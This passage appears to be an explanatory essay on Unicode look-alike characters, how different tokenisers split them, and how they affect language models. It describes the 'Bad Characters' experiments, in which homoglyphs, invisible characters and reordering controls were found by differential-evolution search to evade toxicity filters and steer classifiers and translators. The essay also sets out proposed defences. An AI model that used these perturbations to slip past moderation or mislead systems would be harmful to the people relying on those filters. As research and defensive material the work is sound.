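# Unicode look-alike characters and text compression

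## Characters, tokens and what text compression keeps

Unicode is the standard that gives a number to every character computers store as text, from the Latin alphabet to Egyptian hieroglyphs and emoji. Characters that look alike are called homoglyphs. For example, Latin o and Cyrillic о look identical in most fonts, but a computer stores them under different numbers and treats them as different letters.

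Text compression here means anything that makes a text shorter or smaller. Examples include a ZIP file, a summary, a prompt to a language model with half its words removed, and the list of numbers a search system uses to index a page. People usually check the result by reading it, which doesn't reveal differences they can't see. A look-alike letter may survive compression unchanged, be replaced by the ordinary letter, or cause a whole word to be lost, and the meaning of the sentence may depend on that word.

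### Code points, glyphs and bytes

Unicode assigns each character a number called its code point. Code points are conventionally written in hexadecimal (base 16) after the prefix U+, so Latin o is U+006F and Cyrillic о is U+043E. The standard has room for 1,114,112 code points. *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), counts more than 150,000 characters in 168 scripts as of version 16.0.

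A code point does not specify a shape. To display text, a program looks up a drawing, called a glyph, for each code point in a font. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter on the standard's design, leaves these drawings to font makers, so one code point can have many glyphs. The letter a is U+0061 in both Times and Courier, upright or bold, and Cyrillic п has one customary italic shape in Russia and another in Serbia. Homoglyphs are the reverse case, in which two code points share a drawing. Most fonts draw Latin o and Cyrillic о alike, though no rule requires it.

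Files hold bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), so software needs a further rule for turning code points into bytes. Almost the entire web uses the rule known as UTF-8. It spends one byte on each character of ASCII, the old American code for English letters, digits and punctuation. Cyrillic and Greek letters take two bytes, most Chinese characters three, and emoji mostly four. In hexadecimal, the word "not" looks like this:

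- with Latin o: 6E 6F 74
- with Cyrillic о: 6E D0 BE 74

A program that searches a file for "not" looks for the bytes 6E 6F 74, so it misses a version containing a look-alike character. In UTF-8, the look-alike's bytes cannot match an ASCII letter by chance, because every byte of a multi-byte character is 128 or higher and every ASCII byte is lower.

### Why Unicode has more than one o

Unicode tries to avoid duplicate characters, but only within a script. The letter y has different names in French, German and English, yet all three languages share one code point for it. The Unicode Consortium lists Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron among the few cases where it accepts visual ambiguity, on the grounds that the letters belong to three scripts and that many older encodings already kept them separate.

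In a technical note on the Unicode site, Whistler (2023) explains why Unicode encodes look-alike letters separately. Nearly every earlier character set that covered Greek or Cyrillic had a basic Latin alphabet plus a full Greek or Cyrillic one, with separate codes for the look-alikes. If Unicode had only one o, software could not have converted a Russian file to Unicode and then recovered the same file. Changing case would also have been harder, because Latin B becomes b in lower case, Cyrillic В becomes в, and Greek Β becomes β. If all three capitals shared a code point, software would have to identify the language before it could convert a word to lower case.

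GSM 03.38, a character set for mobile phones with room for only 128 codes, merged Greek capitals with their Latin look-alikes and left out Greek small letters. According to Whistler, such schemes never spread beyond the narrow uses they were designed for. Unicode cannot merge its homoglyphs now because its stability rules forbid moving or removing a character once it has a code point, so programs that process Unicode text have to handle them.

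### Homoglyphs and invisible characters

*Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a study of how look-alike characters distort linguists' word counts, uses an existing definition of homoglyphs as identical or highly similar glyphs with different code points. Whether two glyphs are highly similar depends on the font. The digit 1 and the lowercase letter l look nearly the same in Times New Roman but are usually easy to tell apart in typefaces designed for programmers.

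Invisible characters, a related problem, are code points that draw nothing of their own. One example is the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), which keeps two neighbouring letters from joining up. In English text, invisible characters are nearly always left over by accident or inserted to deceive, but elsewhere they can affect meaning or appearance. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian word that means "names of" without the non-joiner and "a letter" with it. Many emoji also depend on a zero-width joiner to combine two pictures into one.

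A homoglyph replaces a letter, while an invisible character is added to the existing letters. Deleting an invisible character from an English word therefore restores the word, but deleting the Cyrillic о from "nоt" leaves "nt". To repair a homoglyph, software has to substitute the letter it stands for, using a table of look-alikes or a good guess from context. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, a Cambridge thesis on attacks through text encoding, also treats the two as separate classes, alongside reading-order manipulations and deletion characters.

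### The valve

The example throughout is the sentence "The valve is not safe". Its look-alike version, "The valve is nоt safe", replaces the o in "not" with the Cyrillic о (U+043E). Both versions have 21 characters, but in UTF-8 the first takes 21 bytes and the second takes 22.

Dropping "the" from the warning "The valve is not safe" does no harm, but dropping "not" reverses its meaning. The result, "The valve is safe", is a grammatical sentence that gives the reader no reason to suspect a word is missing.

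People usually worry about homoglyphs because they can mislead human readers. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* notes that a machine can easily tell any two strings apart while a person may not, and it focuses on the person who ends up on the wrong website. But a person reading the valve sentence gets the meaning right, and any trouble comes from a machine registering a difference that the reader doesn't see.

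### Tokens, embeddings and surprisal

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin describe the common method of building this vocabulary, which starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins that pair into a new unit, and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. The resulting vocabulary has roughly 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Most English words have their own entry, while rarer strings are split into several smaller ones.

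Writing the common word "not" with a Cyrillic о ("nоt") changes its bytes, so they no longer match the tokeniser's entry for the ordinary word. A tokeniser that works on the raw text will normally split the altered word into a few fragments. The fragments vary between tokenisers, and some may clean the text first. Ordinary words can also be split if they are less frequent. Jurafsky and Martin compare a line from an English recipe, whose 14 words each get a single token, with its Spanish original, whose 16 words and punctuation take 33 tokens, with "hondo" (deep) split into "h" and "ondo". They warn that such splitting can leave a model with a poor representation of meaning, and that it makes tokenised texts longer and training more expensive.

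The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Training adjusts the table so that tokens with similar uses get similar lists. The entry for "not" is shaped by an enormous number of sentences. The fragments of "nоt" have their own entries, shaped by other words, including Russian ones. Later layers combine neighbouring tokens, so the model may still infer from the surrounding words that the fragments spell "not", but it can't look this up directly in the table. A model can also reduce a whole sentence or page to a single list of numbers, which is also called an embedding, and search systems compare those lists.

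A language model also gives a probability to each possible next token. Surprisal turns that probability, p, into a measure of how unexpected the token is:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a token's probability adds one bit. A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1 halved three times. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

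Compression programs can use surprisal in opposite ways. A program that must restore the text exactly can encode each token in about as many bits as its surprisal, so an unexpected token makes the file bigger. A program that shortens text by deletion may remove the tokens with the lowest surprisal, on the theory that a reader could have guessed them. A stray Cyrillic letter in an English sentence is usually a surprise, so it should make the first program's file bigger. In the second program, it might keep the word from being deleted, or keep only some fragments of it.

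### Exact and inexact compression

Lossless compression, as in a ZIP file, lets the user restore the original bit for bit. After decompression, the look-alike sentence still contains U+043E and keeps its meaning, though the look-alikes may make the compressed file slightly larger.

Lossy compression throws something away for good. It does so in different ways, and a homoglyph meets different risks in each:

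- Deleting tokens. The output consists of pieces of the input, in order, with the rest cut out. Whatever remains is an exact copy, odd letters and all. The danger is that "nоt", or part of it, lands among the cuts.
- Rewriting as a summary. A model produces new text and need not copy anything. It can put "not" back in ordinary letters without anyone having asked for a repair, and it can also misunderstand.
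- Encoding as a vector. A text of any length becomes a list of numbers whose length does not change, and there is no text left to read. A swapped letter shows up only as a shift in the numbers, which may or may not be large enough to alter what a search returns.

### Four outcomes for one word

The substituted word can end up in one of four states. This table illustrates each one with invented outputs.

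| Outcome | Possible output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with its odd code point | "valve nоt safe" (U+043E) | A person reads the warning; a search for "not" misses it |
| Repaired to the ordinary letter | "valve not safe" (U+006F) | Person and software agree |
| Lost | "valve safe" | The warning has become an assurance |
| Read as something else | "valve has NT safety rating" | The model took the fragments for an abbreviation |

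Word-counting software already produces three of the four outcomes. Di Cristofaro gave three programs popular with linguists a file of 8,160 different printable characters, all either Latin or symbols shared between scripts. Sketch Engine rewrote many of the styled letters as plain ones, which is repair. LancsBox X changed nothing and listed 7,272 distinct items. AntConc, which lets the user set which characters count as part of a word, listed 2,000 and left out the rest. These programs only count, and the file contained no Cyrillic, so the figures don't measure how often a language model would lose a "nоt" spelled with a Cyrillic "о". But three well-regarded tools can handle the same input differently, and someone who saw only one tool's output would have no reason to suspect it.

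A substitution survives a process if the outputs for the original and look-alike texts still differ afterwards, even if the look-alike character itself is gone. Suppose a summariser turns the ordinary sentence into "Valve not safe" and the look-alike into "Valve safe". The Cyrillic letter U+043E is gone, but the substitution has survived and reversed the meaning of the summary. If the summariser drops "not" from both, the substitution has not survived. Both summaries are wrong, but the Cyrillic letter did not cause the error.

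A text escapes a process if the process should have matched, merged or shortened it along with the ordinary text but failed to recognise it. For example, a text escapes a duplicate remover that keeps both valve sentences as separate documents. Surviving and escaping often occur together, but not always. The two sentences' vectors may differ slightly, so that the substitution survives, while the search system still ranks the sentences as near-identical, so that nothing escapes.

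### Who swaps letters, and why

Look-alike characters often get into text by accident. On the standard Russian keyboard, the letter с is on the same key as Latin c, so a typist who switches layouts a moment late can produce a word that looks right but has one letter from the wrong alphabet. Software that turns scanned pages into text can also mix alphabets. If it supports both, it can only use a letter's shape and its neighbours to choose between them, and worn or smudged pages make errors more likely. Some people choose unusual characters for their looks. Di Cristofaro, whose study draws partly on a year of Instagram posts by 13 fashion brands, links such letters to the role of typefaces in a brand's identity.

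Deception can target people. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo describes the standard case, in which someone registers the user name "admin" with a Cyrillic а and passes for the administrator. Fake web addresses work the same way. Deception can also target machines, while the human reader notices nothing. Boucher changed the encoding of texts without changing how they looked, and tested the results on translation systems, toxic content detectors and search engines. He feared, among other harms, hate speech that moderation fails to catch and disinformation campaigns.

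Other people use look-alikes to protect their own writing. An author may swap letters to try to make a page less useful to programs that collect text for training, and a publisher can give each copy of a document its own pattern of look-alikes to trace a leak. Both methods fail if later processing removes the substitutions, for example when someone restores the ordinary letters before copying the text. The author's method can also cause problems for readers. Screen readers, which speak text aloud for blind people, may misread an altered word, and anyone who searches the page for that word will not find it.

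## One word in four tokenisers

The tokeniser is the first part of a language model to process a swapped letter, and it is itself a compressor. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-pair encoding, the standard method, grew out of a data-compression algorithm. It gives frequent strings short codes, so "not" takes a single token. An unusual spelling of "not" takes more, and some tokenisers have no code for it.

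The four spellings below differ only in the middle letter.

| Spelling | Middle letter | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| not | Latin o, U+006F | 6E 6F 74 |
| nоt | Cyrillic о, U+043E | 6E D0 BE 74 |
| nｏt | full-width ｏ, U+FF4F | 6E EF BD 8F 74 |
| n𝐨t | mathematical bold 𝐨, U+1D428 | 6E F0 9D 90 A8 74 |

Full-width letters are for lining up Latin text with Chinese and Japanese characters, and the bold alphabet is for formulas. A careful reader will notice that both look odd, but the Cyrillic letter looks like an ordinary Latin one.

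### Byte-pair encoding

The tokenisers of GPT-2, GPT-4o and Llama 3 use byte-pair encoding on raw bytes. Training repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of tokens until the vocabulary reaches a planned size. The Luganda language model described in *Pearl-Chat* (2026) has a vocabulary of 8,192 entries.

Suppose the training text consists of "not" ten times, "no" six times, "hot" three times and "nor" twice. The pair n+o occurs 18 times and o+t 13 times, so the first merge creates "no". After that, o+t occurs only three times, because the other ten o's are now part of "no". The pair no+t occurs ten times, so the second merge creates "not". Real vocabularies come from much more text, and their tokens often include the space before a word, but the procedure is the same.

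To tokenise new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. In "not", the first merge produces "no" and the second produces "not". The first merge needs 6E (n) followed by 6F (o), but in the Cyrillic spelling the byte after n is D0, so the merge can't apply. Without "no", the second merge can't apply either.

The two bytes of the Cyrillic о will usually merge because the letter is common in Russian text, so the word probably becomes three tokens (n, о and t). The full-width and bold letters are rarer, and a tokeniser may have learned only some of the merges inside them, or none. The full-width spelling therefore takes three to five tokens and the bold one three to six. These splits are illustrative, but published splits of ordinary typos follow the same pattern. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 14 tokenisers,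 shows that GPT-2's tokeniser keeps "doctor" as one token but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro".

A tokeniser could learn "nоt", spelled with a Cyrillic о, as one token if that spelling appeared often enough in its training text. Altıntaş and colleagues make this point about "teh", which is more likely to get its own entry in a vocabulary built from web pages than in one built from edited text. Few sources of training text would contain the Cyrillic spelling of "not" often enough.

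Byte-level encoding can encode any text because every byte is in the vocabulary. Joining the tokens restores the original text, including the Cyrillic letter. In the previous section's terms, this tokeniser keeps the unusual code point and leaves the model to handle it.

### WordPiece and the unknown token

Google's BERT, a model that many classifiers and search systems build on, uses a method called WordPiece. WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging symbols, but it picks the merges that most raise the likelihood of the training text. To split a word, it finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the word's beginning, cuts that off, and repeats the search on the rest. If no entry matches at any step, it discards the pieces it has already found and returns a single unknown token for the whole word.

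A correctly spelled word can also become the unknown token. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish "ineğin" (the cow's), which the multilingual version of BERT could not represent. It split the misspelling "inekin" into "in" and "ekin", so only the misspelling reached the model in readable pieces.

How multilingual BERT tokenises a look-alike spelling of "not" depends on which single letters are in its vocabulary. Its training text included Russian, so it probably has an entry for a Cyrillic о inside a word and splits "nоt" into n, о and t. If it has no entry for the full-width or bold letter, it returns the unknown token. These outcomes are again illustrative.

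The unknown token does more damage than a bad split because it preserves nothing of the word it replaced. The tokeniser would turn "The valve is n𝐨t safe" and "The valve is n𝐨w safe" into exactly the same numbers. The model could then guess the missing word only from the rest of the sentence, which fits both.

### SentencePiece and its cleaning rule

SentencePiece is a tokeniser library that can train either a byte-pair vocabulary or a "unigram" one, which starts from a large set of candidate pieces and removes the least useful ones. According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, the library by default cleans text before splitting it, using a variant of NFKC, the Unicode form that replaces compatibility variants with ordinary characters, with some extra tidying of spaces. Google's T5 and Meta's XLM-R, two widely used models, keep this default.

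The rule turns the full-width ｏ and the bold 𝐨, which a reader could notice, into a plain o, so both spellings become "not" before the splitting starts and each gets a single token. It leaves the Cyrillic о unchanged, even though it looks like the Latin o, because Unicode classes it as a separate letter.

The next step for "nоt" depends on the vocabulary. XLM-R covers about a hundred languages, including Russian, so it will probably produce n, о and t. T5 has a narrower vocabulary, which according to Altıntaş and colleagues cannot represent even curly braces. When SentencePiece has no entry for a character and cannot fall back on bytes, it replaces only that character with an unknown token. A model that received n, unknown, t would still have two of the word's three letters, whereas with WordPiece it would have none.

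SentencePiece stores the cleaning rule in the model file, so the same rule runs whenever someone uses the model. Whoever trains the tokeniser can switch cleaning off with the "identity" setting or supply a custom list of replacements. Such a list could map Cyrillic о to Latin o, which would repair the valve warning but would also put a Latin letter into every Russian word containing о.

### Models that read bytes

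Some models do without a learned vocabulary. ByT5, a byte-level relative of T5, treats each byte as a token and has only 259 entries in its table. It splits "not" into three tokens, "nоt" into four, the spelling with a full-width o into five and the one with a bold o into six. Swapping the o puts unfamiliar bytes in the middle of the word, but the n and the t keep their usual token numbers in all four spellings.

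Long byte sequences are expensive to process, so newer designs group the bytes. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, use a small language model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is at each position. Their measure is entropy, the average surprisal over all possible next bytes:

H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | earlier bytes) · log p(xᵢ = v | earlier bytes)

A new group of bytes, called a patch, begins wherever H rises above a threshold. A large model then processes one patch at a time, so predictable stretches of text take little computation. Since H depends only on earlier bytes, the Cyrillic letter can affect it only after the letter's own first byte. It can raise those later values because the text that follows the byte D0 in an English word is hard to predict. The t may therefore end up in a patch of its own.

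Pagnoni and colleagues also restore some memory for spelling by adding embeddings for the strings of three to eight bytes that end at each byte to that byte's own embedding. At the t of "not", the three-byte string is 6E 6F 74, which will have appeared often in training. At the t of "nоt", spelled with a Cyrillic о, it is D0 BE 74. All six strings that end at the t change, while the embedding of the byte t itself stays the same.

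The table sets the four designs side by side. The byte counts are exact. The other splits are illustrative.

| Spelling | Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2, GPT-4o) | WordPiece (BERT) | SentencePiece default (T5, XLM-R) | Single bytes (ByT5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 token | 1 token | 1 token | 3 tokens |
| nоt (Cyrillic) | 3 tokens: n, о, t | 3 tokens, or 1 unknown | 3 tokens, perhaps with an unknown in the middle | 4 tokens |
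| nｏt (full-width) | 3 to 5 tokens | 1 unknown | 1 token: not | 5 tokens |
| n𝐨t (bold) | 3 to 6 tokens | 1 unknown | 1 token: not | 6 tokens |

### What the cleaning rules change

A tokeniser's name doesn't reliably indicate how it cleans text. Gemma 2 and Phi-3 both use SentencePiece-style splitting, yet Altıntaş and colleagues list neither as normalising Unicode. Qwen 3 and Aya apply NFC, a milder form of normalisation than NFKC. NFC combines an e and a separate accent into the single code point é, but it leaves all four o's unchanged.

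| Tokeniser | Unicode cleaning | Cyrillic о | Full-width ｏ | Bold 𝐨 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 | none | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Gemma 2, Phi-3 | none | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Qwen 3, Aya | NFC | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Multilingual BERT | none | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| T5, XLM-R, XGLM | NFKC or a variant of it | unchanged | becomes o | becomes o |
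| ByT5, Byte Latent Transformer | none | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Altıntaş and colleagues could measure how much this matters because they trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenisers. Each has about a billion parameters, and all share the same architecture, training documents and starting values. They then asked the models simple multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in normal and altered spelling. They report the relative drop in accuracy, so 0.10 means a model lost a tenth of its original score.

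With full-width letters, the model using XGLM's tokeniser lost 0.07, while the other 13 lost between 0.51 and 0.73. XGLM's tokeniser had a similar lead on other styled alphabets, including mathematical "double-struck" letters. It is the only one of the 14 that applies NFKC, which is very likely the reason for the gap.

With homoglyphs such as Cyrillic о, the average drop was only 0.11. XGLM's tokeniser did well here too, with a drop of 0.03, but Phi-3's matched it without any Unicode cleaning, which fits the expectation that NFKC doesn't help against Cyrillic letters. Aya's had the largest drop, 0.28. The smaller differences deserve little weight because the English part of the benchmark has 1,180 examples across 42 kinds of alteration, or about 28 per kind, so a drop of 0.03 could be a single question. The two averages also don't show that full-width letters are inherently worse than Cyrillic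 ones, because the styling tests restyle whole questions or answer choices, while a homoglyph swap can change only letters that have a look-alike.

Cleaning can also lose information. *Package opennlp.tools.util.normalizer*, part of the documentation for the language-processing toolkit Apache OpenNLP, describes NFKC as lossy and recommends it as a deliberate choice for search rather than a safe default. The rule that repairs a full-width o also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10² valves" becomes "102 valves". Altıntaş and colleagues also note that a model with XGLM's tokeniser cannot faithfully write styled characters.

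The same trade-off applies to invisible characters. Multilingual BERT and XGLM remove zero-width characters or replace them with standard ones, while ByT5 keeps all three bytes of each. The 14 models lost 0.24 on average when Persian questions contained stray zero-width characters, but the one with multilingual BERT's tokeniser lost only 0.09. The one with XGLM's tokeniser lost 0.19, so removal can't be the whole explanation. Removal also erases the legitimate non-joiner that distinguishes "names of" from "a letter" in Persian.

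### Why the fragments get different embeddings

The rows of the embedding table start as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, measures its error, and corrects the rows of the tokens in that passage. It does not correct the rows of other tokens unless it reuses the table for its predictions.

The row for "not" therefore comes from sentences in which it reversed a claim, while the row for n comes from algebra, abbreviations and fragments of rare words. The row for the Cyrillic о comes mostly from Russian, where it is both a common letter and a word meaning "about". The model's input doesn't include the shapes of characters, so two rows become similar only if their tokens appear in similar contexts.

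Tokens that look identical can still have similar rows if they appear in the same words. Altıntaş and colleagues mention that a tokeniser without Unicode cleaning may hold two tokens for é, one a single code point and the other an e plus an accent. Both appear in the same French words, so training is likely to give them similar rows. Latin o and Cyrillic о don't share words in this way.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) proposes replacing the learned table with rows the model computes from each token's bytes, so tokens with similar bytes start out close together. This should help with ordinary misspellings, which leave most bytes in place. It would probably do little for a Cyrillic о, whose bytes D0 BE have nothing in common with the Latin o's 6F, because a character's bytes don't depend on what it looks like.

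### Recovering the word from its neighbours

A language model passes these rows through many layers, and the early ones seem to reassemble words that were split into several tokens. Researchers call this detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, who used it to describe how early layers map each of these words to one meaning.

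*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how a model combines the pieces of a word in two steps. First, attention, which moves information between positions in a text, brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The feed-forward parts of the model, which work on one position at a time, then retrieve a representation of the complete word. For "unhappiness", split as "un", "h" and "appiness", this representation becomes available at "appiness". The study found the same process in artificially split words that normally have their own token, and it suggests that models hold an "inner lexicon" in addition to the tokeniser's vocabulary.

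*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested the first step by taking a single attention vector from an early layer while the model processed one word and inserting it while the model processed another. The model then reconstructed the word the vector came from instead of the one it was processing, which is strong evidence that the early layers use this signal to build words.

Correct pieces still spell the word, but a Cyrillic о is harder to handle because it makes one piece wrong. To read n, о, t as "not", a model must either have seen such mixtures in training or infer the word from the remaining letters and the context. It has a good chance in the valve sentence, because English has few three-letter words that begin with n and end with t, and of "not", "net", "nut" and "nit", only "not" fits between "The valve is" and "safe". A byte-level model can reason the same way, but a model that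 received WordPiece's unknown token can't.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular chat models recognise many homoglyphs but miss some, including one look-alike of the digit 7. Larger models may recognise more of them. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokeniser, and the average drop changed little with size (0.26, 0.26 and 0.22). But the larger models did better in the category they call noise, which includes homoglyphs.

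### Extra tokens

Suppose each word of "The valve is not safe" is one token. The Cyrillic spelling then raises the count from five to seven, an increase of 40 per cent. In a longer text, the effect depends on how many words someone has altered. At 1.3 tokens per word, a page of 1,000 words takes 1,300 tokens. If every tenth word has a swapped letter that adds two tokens, the page takes 1,500, about 15 per cent more. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so the altered page costs more. Every model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, so the altered page leaves less room for other text.

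Byte-level models need more tokens even before a look-alike is swapped in. ByT5 uses 4.40 tokens for an average English word, while the other 13 tokenisers in *TokSuite* use between 1.14 and 1.75. The swap adds only one more token to the valve sentence. More generally, *Kronecker Embeddings* estimates that a byte-level model reads about 1,000 bytes for an English text of 200 tokens. Grouping bytes into patches offsets much of this increase and lets a model use more computation on an unfamiliar word and less on predictable text.

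### Character noise with and without a tokeniser

Homoglyphs are one kind of character noise, which also includes typos, scanning errors and random letters. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared character noise with word noise, in which whole words go missing, across 18 language models and nine models that turn sentences into vectors. At the same rate of corruption, changing characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping words, because each changed character made the tokeniser re-split the surrounding word.

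For the nine sentence models, the share of performance that remains at noise rate ε fits a curve of about e^(−kε). Under word noise, k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57, so the models keep about 86 per cent of their score when a tenth of the words are missing. Under character noise, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, so they keep between 42 and 57 per cent when a tenth of the characters are replaced. These rates are not equivalent, since replacing a tenth of all characters damages about four in ten five-letter words. The differences between models are more informative. Models that shared a tokeniser reacted more similarly to character noise than models with different tokenisers. A model that read single characters lost less performance, as the explanation predicts.

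How much the tokens change does not determine how much the meaning changes. Tao and colleagues found that removing an important word changed a model's representation more than misspelling one, even when both disturbed the token sequence equally. A "not" spelled with a look-alike should therefore do less harm than a missing one, though the study tested random and mistyped characters, not look-alikes.

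Reading bytes should solve the splitting problem, and there is evidence that it helps somewhat. In *TokSuite*, ByT5's drop on homoglyphs was 0.06, about half the average, even though it had read only 100 gigabytes of text to the XGLM model's 477, because training was fixed at 100 billion tokens. On full-width letters its drop was 0.54, only slightly better than the average of 0.57. Pagnoni and colleagues report that their patch-based model handles noisy input better than models with tokenisers and matches Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters for the same training computation.

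*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) is less favourable to byte models. It compares a byte model using fixed-size patches with a byte-pair model of the same depth and width, at 350 million parameters. The byte model did better on a test of character manipulation after both had the same extra training. The byte-pair model predicted text, code and mathematics better, using 4.9 to 9.3 per cent fewer bits per byte, and did better on factual recall. Fixed patches are cruder than entropy-based ones, and the models are small, which may explain part of the difference from Pagnoni and colleagues' results.

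Another option is to convert an existing model. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) took a trained model of 27 billion parameters, replaced its vocabulary with single bytes, and trained it further. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model's score rose by 8.8 points on CUTE, a test of spelling and letter manipulation, and by 12.2 points on a Chinese counterpart. The model became slower and lost some information about Chinese characters, such as their pronunciation and number of strokes. Neither of these 2026 comparisons tested homoglyphs. Better access to letters should make it easier to detect that the middle letter of "nоt" is not Latin, but the model still has to learn from its training text that the bytes D0 BE can stand for an o.

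## Translation, classification and web search: the Cambridge experiments

Splitting "nоt" into three pieces does harm only if it changes how the system behind the tokeniser behaves. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues appear to have made the first broad measurement of this in *Bad Characters* (2021), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. They tested translators, toxicity filters and other language software, and found that a single hidden change could significantly reduce a system's performance and that three could break most of the systems. Boucher's thesis gives a fuller account of these experiments and of a later study of search engines.

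### Four kinds of hidden change

The researchers tested homoglyphs, invisible characters, and two other ways of changing stored text without changing its appearance.

Reordering uses control characters that Unicode provides for mixing left-to-right scripts, such as Latin, with right-to-left ones, such as Arabic. These characters can make software display text in a different order from the file. In one of Boucher's examples, the reader sees a request to send money to account 1234, but the file stores the digits as 4321. When a translation system translated the request, the French output contained account number 4321.

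Deletion uses old control characters such as the backspace. A file can contain an extra letter followed by a backspace, and software that applies the backspace displays neither. Deletion is harder to use in practice because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, and most web browsers show traces of it.

The researchers made zero to five changes to each text. A swapped letter, an invisible character, a reordering and a letter with its backspace each counted as one change, although a reordering adds ten characters to the file. Comparing the four kinds at the same count therefore favours reordering. The researchers took the homoglyphs from Unicode's list of look-alikes.

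### Searching for the worst change

Even a short sentence can be changed in too many ways to test them all, so the researchers used differential evolution, a method that gradually improves a group of candidate solutions. It needs only a system's output, so it also works on commercial services whose models are secret.

Each candidate was a list of numbers that specified where to make the changes and which characters to use. The search started with 32 random candidates. To improve one of them, it picked three others (a, b and c) and replaced some of the candidate's numbers with

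aₖ + F × (bₖ − cₖ)

where k is the position in the list and F is a fixed weight between 0 and 2. If the new version scored at least as well as the old one, it took the old one's place. The search stopped after at most ten rounds and returned the best candidate.

When the goal was to damage a translation, the score was the Levenshtein distance between the translations of the original and altered texts, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one translation into the other. When the goal was to slow a system down, the score was the running time.

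The results therefore describe the worst changes that a short search could find. A typist's stray Cyrillic letter will usually do less harm, though the difference may be small for classifiers. Boucher reports that when the researchers made changes by hand, the first or second random attempt tended to work, particularly on models with few possible answers.

### Translation and classification

The researchers tested five open models and three commercial services. The table gives the strongest effect of any of the four kinds of change, with up to five changes per text.

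| Task | System | Texts | Strongest reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French translation | Facebook's Fairseq | 500 | Quality fell as changes increased; running time at least doubled |
| Translation | Google Translate, Microsoft Azure | 20 | Quality fell as changes increased |
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's Toxic Content Classifier | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Google's Perspective | 50 | Performance fell as changes increased |
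| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Facebook's RoBERTa | 100 | Gave the answer the researchers chose in up to 80.0% of trials |
| Finding names in text | A BERT model | 500 | Gave at least one word the label they chose in up to 90.2% of trials |
| Classifying emotions | A DistilBERT model | 500 | Gave the label they chose in up to 79.2% of trials |

The last three percentages are less dramatic than they look because the researchers tried to produce every possible label, including the correct one. With three labels, RoBERTa would have given the target label about a third of the time without any changes. But in a separate test on 500 sentences, a single change was enough to reduce RoBERTa's accuracy substantially.

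The percentages also don't isolate homoglyphs. Boucher plots a separate homoglyph curve for many of these tasks but gives a number only for the combined maximum. He reports that homoglyphs degraded all eight systems, and that adding more homoglyphs degraded them further. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier, the name finder or the emotion classifier. He suspects that IBM's tokeniser discarded them.

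Homoglyphs can change the meaning of a translation. When the researchers replaced three letters in "I just can't believe where she was" with homoglyphs, the French translation meant roughly that the speaker could not underestimate the place where the scribe was. In another test, Google Translate's English-to-Russian service correctly left "PayPal" as a name, but when the researchers replaced Latin a with Cyrillic а, it returned "папа", the Russian for "dad". Both outputs contained real words, so a reader who saw only the translation might not suspect a fault in the input.

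Sentences that the researchers altered for Google Translate also damaged Microsoft's translations, and vice versa. This suggests that the weakness was not specific to one company's software. It also means that someone could prepare a harmful text without access to the system that would process it.

These models were small by current standards, and most were trained for a single task. A classifier with three possible labels must choose one of them, however odd the input looks, but a modern chat model can point out the strange letter or work out the word from context. The percentages therefore don't indicate how often a current general-purpose model would misread the valve warning.

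### Proposed repairs

Boucher considers homoglyphs the hardest of the four kinds of attack to defend against. Software can usually strip out invisible characters and apply reorderings and deletions before the model receives the text, but it has to replace a homoglyph with the right letter.

Software could use a table to replace rare look-alikes with common letters, but Unicode's size makes such a table difficult to build. It could also check each word for mixed scripts, since words rarely combine alphabets even though sentences often combine languages. This check would flag the Cyrillic о between two Latin letters in "nоt". The software could then replace it with the look-alike from the word's main alphabet, or stop and alert someone.

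Discarding suspicious words would be simpler, but Boucher warns that it would give attackers a new way to attack. In the valve sentence, for example, it would delete "not". The script check also misses look-alikes within one alphabet. In 2000, fraudsters imitated paypal.com by replacing the small l with a capital I. Boucher's most general defence is to turn the text into an image and read it back with character recognition.

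### Newer tests on classifiers

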